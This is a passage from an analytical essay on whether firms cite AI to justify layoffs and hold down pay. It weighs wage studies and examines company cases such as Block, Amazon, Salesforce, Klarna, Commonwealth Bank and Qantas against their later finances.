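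This worsens the worker's fallback in pay talks, but it does not show that anyone mentioned AI in them. Azar and colleagues point out that lower demand for exposed work, choosier employers or difficulty moving into other occupations would produce the same result. An employer can take advantage of any of these without mentioning AI.

The evidence that AI claims themselves lower pay is much weaker. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are capturing the gains from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff. They did not measure productivity or profits at those firms, so this is a guess about why pay lagged. Arnoud's study of the threat of automation makes it plausible that AI claims lower pay, but he did not record what employers told their staff.

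None of these wage studies links a firm's statements about AI to the pay it offers, so they cannot show how common the practice is. Better evidence would come from recruiters' notes, minutes of union negotiations, or internal messages in which managers cite AI as a reason for a smaller raise. But few American developers have a union, and individual pay talks are private.

Employers could also lower pay in ways that ordinary wage data would miss, such as by giving smaller share grants or moving jobs to a lower grade. Suppose a company offered $150,000 for a "senior developer" in 2024 and now advertises the same work as a "mid-level" job at $130,000, saying that AI does the difficult parts. The offer has fallen by 13%, but pay within each grade has not changed.

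### A comparison that would test the accusation

Researchers could compare pay offers for the same kind of developer in the same city from firms that have cited AI and firms that have not, before and after the first group did so. They would also need to include firms that gave other reasons for layoffs, because a layoff can lower pay offers whatever the explanation.

| Employers in one city | Average offer before | Average offer after | Change |
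|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off staff and cited AI | $150,000 | $144,000 | −$6,000 |
| Laid off staff and gave another reason | $150,000 | $146,000 | −$4,000 |
| Neither laid off staff nor cited AI | $150,000 | $153,000 | +$3,000 |

Offers at shrinking firms that cited AI were $9,000 below those at firms that neither shrank nor cited AI, while offers at shrinking firms that never mentioned AI were $7,000 below. Citing AI could account for at most the remaining $2,000 if the two groups of shrinking firms were otherwise alike. Some of the $2,000 might come from AI tools that had actually reduced firms' need for developers, so the researchers would also have to match firms on how much they used AI. They should define jobs by their tasks rather than their titles, and include share grants at their value on the day of the offer.

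Much of the data already exists. Azar and colleagues had data on advertised pay by firm, occupation and city, and earnings-call transcripts show when each listed company began discussing AI and its staff. Job adverts would still miss what happens during negotiation. An experiment could get closer to measuring this by showing developers identical job offers, adding a sentence about the company's AI agents to half of them, and asking for the lowest salary they would accept.

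## Company cases: statements set against later events

Statistics on jobs and pay cannot explain why a particular company laid people off. We can get closer to an explanation by comparing what its managers announced with its finances beforehand and its actions afterwards. Outsiders can make at least part of that comparison for the seven companies below.

| Company | Date of announcement | Jobs | Type of work | Developers among them |
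|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | February 2024 | Work equal to 700 jobs | Customer service | No |
| Commonwealth Bank of Australia | July 2025 | 45 | Call centre | No |
| Salesforce | September 2025 | About 4,000 | Customer support | Few, if any |
| Amazon | October 2025 and January 2026 | About 30,000 | Corporate jobs of all kinds | Yes, many |
| ASML | January 2026 | About 1,700 | Mostly managers in technology and IT | Mostly their managers |
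| Block | February 2026 | Over 4,000 | The whole company | Yes |
| Qantas | November 2026 | About 850 | Finance, purchasing, personnel and marketing first | No |

ASML, a Dutch maker of machines for producing computer chips, did not cite AI, which makes it a useful comparison for the others.

### Block before and after February 2026

Block, which runs the payment service Square and the money app Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, Jack Dorsey claimed that a smaller team could already do more with AI and that the tools' abilities were "compounding faster every week". He also told staff that the business was strong and profitability was improving, according to NewsX.

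Block's accounts support his denial of financial trouble. Gross profit, which is revenue minus direct costs, rose 17% in 2025 to $10.36 billion, and its growth rate increased from 9% in the first quarter to 24% in the fourth. Operating profit was $1.71 billion.

A profitable company can still have too many staff, and Block had been shrinking for two years. According to Huang (2026), it tripled its workforce between 2019 and 2022, and Dorsey acknowledged that it had grown too much. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again* puts the workforce at 13,000 in late 2023, before cuts of about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025. Mason's *Jack Dorsey's Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* notes that Block's share price had lagged during this restructuring.

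Another round of layoffs was under way at Block less than three weeks before the AI announcement. *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported that managers were warning hundreds of employees during annual performance reviews that they might lose their jobs. If Dorsey's headcount still included those employees, up to a quarter of the 4,000 cuts were part of the earlier plan.

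Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance chief, told Fortune (2026) that she did not think the cuts were "about bloat". Fortune reported that gross profit per employee had risen from about $750,000 in 2024 to $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if Block met its targets. But about four-fifths of the expected gain in 2026 comes from having fewer employees. The $12.2 billion in gross profit that Block was forecasting for 2026 would come to $1.22 million each with 10,000 employees and $2.03 million each with 6,000.

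Six thousand people would each have to produce 67% more to do the work of 10,000. Gains of that size in code changes were becoming credible at well-equipped software companies in early 2026, but nobody had shown them across a whole company that also employs lawyers, salespeople and fraud investigators. AI tools were therefore unlikely in February to be doing all the work of the 4,000 people Block dismissed. Block also dismissed people whose jobs focused on AI, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that it was not simply cutting jobs whose tasks AI had taken over.

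Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach 2026). Critics often cite that jump as the reward for blaming AI, although the average share-price reaction to AI layoffs was close to zero. Investors may also have been responding to Block's profit forecast. In the same letter, the company raised its 2026 forecast for adjusted operating income, which excludes some unusual costs, to $3.20 billion, 54% more than in 2025. Much of that increase would come from a lower wage bill, whether AI or something else had made the jobs unnecessary.

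### Block's results since the cuts

Block has done well since it cut staff. Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that adjusted operating income rose from $480 million to $923 million in the third quarter. Gross profit grew 22% from a year earlier, close to the 24% growth in the last quarter before the cuts. Growth at Square rose from 7% to 14%.

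*Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026), from the investors' website 24/7 Wall St., attributes the rise in profit "almost entirely" to Cash App's lending business, as new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion. This explanation leaves out the wage savings from the February cuts, which Block expects to be $800 million to $900 million a year. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter, which could account for about half of the $443 million increase in profit.

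Lending still makes the results a poor test of Dorsey's explanation. Before the layoffs, consumer loans were already growing by 69% a year, and a company can lend more without its developers becoming more productive. Lending also brings losses later, and Block's losses on loans and other money customers owed it rose by 66% to $602 million in the quarter.

Block's spending on product development, which is closer to developers' work, fell 11% to $636 million, according to 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026). The Taiwanese report took lower spending and higher gross profit together as a sign that AI was filling the gap. But an 11% fall is small for a company that cut 40% of its staff. Perhaps developers lost fewer jobs than other employees, or perhaps the remaining developers and their AI tools cost much more than before. In the second case, AI could be doing a lot of the work but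 saving Block less money than the headlines implied.

LeadDev's *The latest tech layoffs have all the hallmarks of AI washing* (2026) reported that former employees disputed Dorsey's account of what the tools could do, and that at least four people said Block had rehired them within weeks. Four people out of 4,000 is too few to show that the cuts had failed. In August, Adams's *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026) reported that Dorsey has said Block now develops and ships products faster. He has a growing commercial interest in that claim, because Block has since put its internal AI tools on sale to other businesses as Builderlab. It expected its first revenue directly from AI tools in the last quarter of 2026.

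Block began cutting jobs again in November, although Dorsey had defended the size of the February layoffs by arguing that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust. Baller Alert, relaying Business Insider, reports that the new cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and the staff who produce training and other content. The message to employees mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not name AI. By December, according to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), Dorsey was emphasising a different problem, a chain of command that slowed down information. This was more a change of emphasis than a new explanation, since his February announcement had already mentioned "smaller and flatter teams" (Fortune, 2026).

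Block's steady growth is good evidence that it could manage without most of the people it dismissed, but weaker evidence that AI replaced them. The facts best fit a company correcting for over-hiring and also cutting jobs it expected AI to take over, with AI already replacing people in some teams. *Four Companies, Four 'AI Layoffs'*, a guide from the recruitment-training company SocialTalent, instead classes Block as a case of substitution because its leaders said AI was already doing a meaningful share of the work. This reasoning is circular because it assumes the leaders' disputed claim is true.

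### Fewer layers at Amazon and ASML

In June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October and another 16,000 in January 2026, together nearly a tenth of its office staff. Many people saw these cuts as Jassy's forecast coming true.

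Two days after Amazon announced layoffs in October, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He blamed the company's culture and said that years of fast growth had left it with too many people and too many layers of management. Consistent with that explanation, Amazon did not tick the box for automation on New York's layoff form. But the memo announcing the cuts had made the reason less clear by describing AI as the most transformative technology since the internet.

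Weak demand does not explain the cuts well either, since Amazon's sales grew 12% in 2025 and its operating profit was about $80 billion. The jobs Amazon cut fit Jassy's explanation only partly. Nearly 40% of the roughly 4,700 October cuts covered by state filings were in engineering, and most engineers do not manage anyone. Amazon may have been correcting its pandemic hiring as well as removing managers.

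Amazon also needed cash for AI. In February 2026 it told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, up from about $131 billion in 2025, much of it for data centres and chips. SocialTalent counts the layoffs as a way to pay for this spending. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $69 billion increase. But the cash Amazon had left after its investments had fallen to about $11 billion in 2025, and $6 billion is more than half of that.

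Funding AI spending is therefore a plausible motive for the cuts, alongside an ordinary reorganisation. Amazon is a poor example of AI washing because its chief executive publicly rejected AI as the explanation for the October round. Lists of AI layoffs often include the company anyway.

ASML made a similar cut in January 2026 without attributing it to AI. It announced about 1,700 job losses, roughly 4% of its workforce, on the same day it reported record quarterly orders of €13 billion. It wanted to remove managers, mainly in its technology and IT departments, because engineers had complained that slow internal processes kept them from engineering. ASML could have cited AI, since much of the demand for its machines comes from makers of AI chips.

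ASML's case shows that a thriving company may cut jobs simply because it has become slow and top-heavy. This matters for Block because Dorsey cited the strength of the business as a reason to believe him, then later explained the cuts much as ASML had explained its own.

### Salesforce's support staff

Of the companies that made large cuts, Salesforce has the strongest claim to have already replaced workers with AI. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, said on a podcast in September 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000 because he needed "less heads". By then, AI agents were handling about half of its customer conversations. Salesforce was profitable and its revenue was growing by about 10% a year, more slowly than in the early 2020s.

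The fact that AI handled half of conversations does not by itself explain a 44% reduction in staff, because AI usually takes the easy ones. Suppose support staff receive 100 questions, of which 50 take five minutes each and 50 take 20 minutes each. If AI answers all the easy questions, it handles half the conversations but saves only 250 of 1,250 minutes, or 20% of the work. For AI to account for the whole reduction, it must also have answered harder questions or reduced the number that customers needed to ask. Salesforce did say that it was receiving fewer support cases.

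Not all of the 4,000 posts were cut through dismissals. The company said it had stopped refilling support posts when people left, and had moved hundreds of employees into sales, professional services and other work. These moves support the claim that AI replaced the work, because a company short of money would have less reason to keep paying people whose work was no longer needed. But the employees it moved were a small part of the 4,000, and the company did not publish a full account of what happened to the rest.

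Salesforce also sells, as Agentforce, the AI agents that it says replaced support jobs, so the claim advertises its product. Customers can check this claim more easily than a general one about efficiency, because they can try Agentforce on their own support requests.

Few if any of these support jobs were in software development. Benioff had separately claimed in December 2024 that Salesforce would hire no more software engineers in 2025 because AI had raised its engineers' productivity by more than 30%. Trials at the time had found smaller gains in tasks completed, and a hiring freeze also saves money. Benioff planned to hire 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople to sell AI products, so he was moving spending from building software to selling it.

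IBTimes UK's *Salesforce Cuts 133 More Jobs Across California and Washington* (2026) reported later job losses in San Francisco, Seattle and Bellevue that took effect in October 2026. Benioff's 2025 remark was about support staff and is not evidence of whether AI replaced the people laid off a year later.

### Reversals at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The assistant had handled two-thirds of customer chats in its first month. Klarna had lost about $1 billion in 2022 and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reasons to save money and to look like an AI company.

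Outside contractors had done much of the work that the assistant took over. Klarna's own workforce also shrank, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mostly because the company stopped replacing people who left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, often spoke of the two reductions together, which made it easy to conclude that the assistant had replaced 2,000 of Klarna's employees.

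In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had put too much weight on cost, that quality had suffered, and that the company would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant, though many headlines presented his remarks as an admission that AI had failed. By November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, and its own workforce had fallen below 3,000.

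In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call-centre jobs, saying that a new AI voice system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. After the union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the bank dropped all 45 cuts in August, apologised and said that the jobs had not been redundant. The bank had just earned a record annual profit of more than A$10 billion.

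The two companies made different mistakes. Klarna's assistant did answer most chats, but Siemiatkowski wrongly expected customers to be content with the answers. The bank was wrong about how many calls it was already getting, which it could have counted before it announced the cuts. Its overtime bill is stronger evidence against its statement than the rehiring is.

Neither reversal proves that managers lied, because rehiring shows that a company needs the work done, not what its managers believed when they made the cut. If a manager sincerely predicts in January that AI will handle 80% of requests by June and it handles only 50%, the company may have to recruit again. A manager who never believed the prediction will also recruit again if orders recover. Only records from before the decision, such as test results, call volumes and budget targets, can show which of these happened.

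Critics less often mention that a company's explanation for layoffs may have been dishonest even if it never rehires. A company that cut staff because it lacked customers will not need them back if the customers don't return.

### Qantas and the work that moved to India

On 10 November 2026 Qantas announced that it would cut about 850 corporate jobs under a contract with the consulting firm Accenture. In an email to staff, chief executive Vanessa Hudson called the speed of change in AI "unprecedented" and said standing still was not an option, according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). The Australian Services Union accused the airline of using AI as an excuse to send jobs to India instead of investing in the technology at home.

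The airline was profitable but under financial pressure. Its annual profit had fallen by about a fifth to A$1.3 billion even though revenue had risen by 7%, and fuel had cost A$610 million more than budgeted. It had also cancelled a A$150 million share buyback.

The best evidence about the jobs is Qantas's own description of the plan, reported in Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). Accenture would take over some corporate services, with its teams in India doing most of the work, and automation and AI would transform those services "over time". If AI could already do these jobs, Qantas would have little reason to move them to India.

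In reply to the charge that AI was only an excuse, Hudson told staff that Qantas spent more than A$1 billion a year on technology but still relied on over 1,000 old applications that did not work well together (IANS, *Qantas to cut 850 jobs, shift roles to India*, 2026). Replacing them is a sensible step before introducing AI, and Accenture has more experience of such projects than an airline. But the need for new software does not explain why the people who pay invoices should be in India, whereas lower wages there do.

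The Qantas case is best described as offshoring presented as part of an AI overhaul, with an anticipatory element. The AI overhaul was only mild cover for the offshoring, because Qantas disclosed the move to India in the same announcement. Hudson's remarks about AI might have misled someone who saw nothing else, but not someone who read the full statement.

Qantas's shares rose 6.3% on the day, according to Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026), but savings from cheaper labour could explain the rise without any AI.

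The first changes are due by mid-2027, so the outcome is not yet known. Qantas has promised to find other jobs for the affected employees where it can. If Accenture's team in India later shrinks because software has taken over its tasks, that would support Hudson's account. If the team stays the same size for years, the union will have been right about the main purpose.

In 2020 Qantas replaced about 1,800 ground staff with contractors and said it had acted for commercial reasons. Australian courts ruled the move illegal because the airline had failed to prove that avoiding future strikes was not among its motives, and in 2025 a judge fined it A$90 million. That law forbids only certain motives and does not prohibit exaggerating the role of AI. But the case shows that a court can learn much more than the public can, because it can question executives under oath and read their internal documents.

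### Several reasons in one announcement

Some technology companies openly gave reasons other than AI for their layoffs, but much of the public discussion ignored them. When the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed about 700 people in May 2026, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, promised to rebuild it around small "AI-native" teams. But his memo mentioned the volatile cryptocurrency market before AI, according to Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026). Coinbase was therefore not using AI to hide its weak market, even if headlines focused on AI.

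TWiST Ticker's *AI job displacement hits Atlassian* reports that Atlassian's job cuts were meant to fund "enterprise sales" as well as AI. Any software firm with slowing growth might put more money into selling to large companies. LeadDev noted that the share prices of Atlassian and Block had fallen sharply before their layoffs.

The main alternative explanation for Meta's job cuts is a failed product. Huang's count of about 13,000 cuts at Meta, Coinbase and Block together implies that Meta made roughly 8,000. Meta partly blamed AI, but it had also retreated from the metaverse, its virtual-worlds project, after spending about $80 billion. In March it announced the closure of its virtual-reality platform Horizon Worlds, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Some developers may have lost their jobs because of that retreat, while others, such as those working on Facebook, may have lost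 theirs to AI or to pay for data centres, so a single explanation is unlikely to account for all 8,000 cuts.

### What the cases share and whom they leave out

Most of these companies were profitable when they made their cuts, so the simplest version of the accusation, that failing firms use AI as an excuse for layoffs, does not describe them well. They had other reasons to shrink, such as surplus staff, expensive AI projects, slow management or cheaper workers abroad.

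AI's role is clearest in customer service, where a company can count the conversations that software completes. Neither Block nor Amazon has published records showing which programming tasks AI had taken over before the layoffs, so its role is least clear for their developers.

These companies are not a representative sample. According to Huang, more than 150 technology companies had cut jobs in 2026 by early June, and few of them received nearly as much attention as Block. Lists of AI layoffs are not representative either. Duarte's *List of Companies Announcing AI-Driven Layoffs* (2025), for example, includes only cases in which someone directly named AI or automation as a cause, so it misses jobs that companies quietly left unfilled.

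Reversals also attract attention, which can make them seem more common than they are. Suppose 100 companies cut jobs and cite AI, and 20 of them later rehire. If journalists write about half of the companies that rehire but only a tenth of the others, readers will hear of ten reversals and eight cuts that lasted. More than half of the reported cases will have ended in rehiring, compared with a fifth of all cases.
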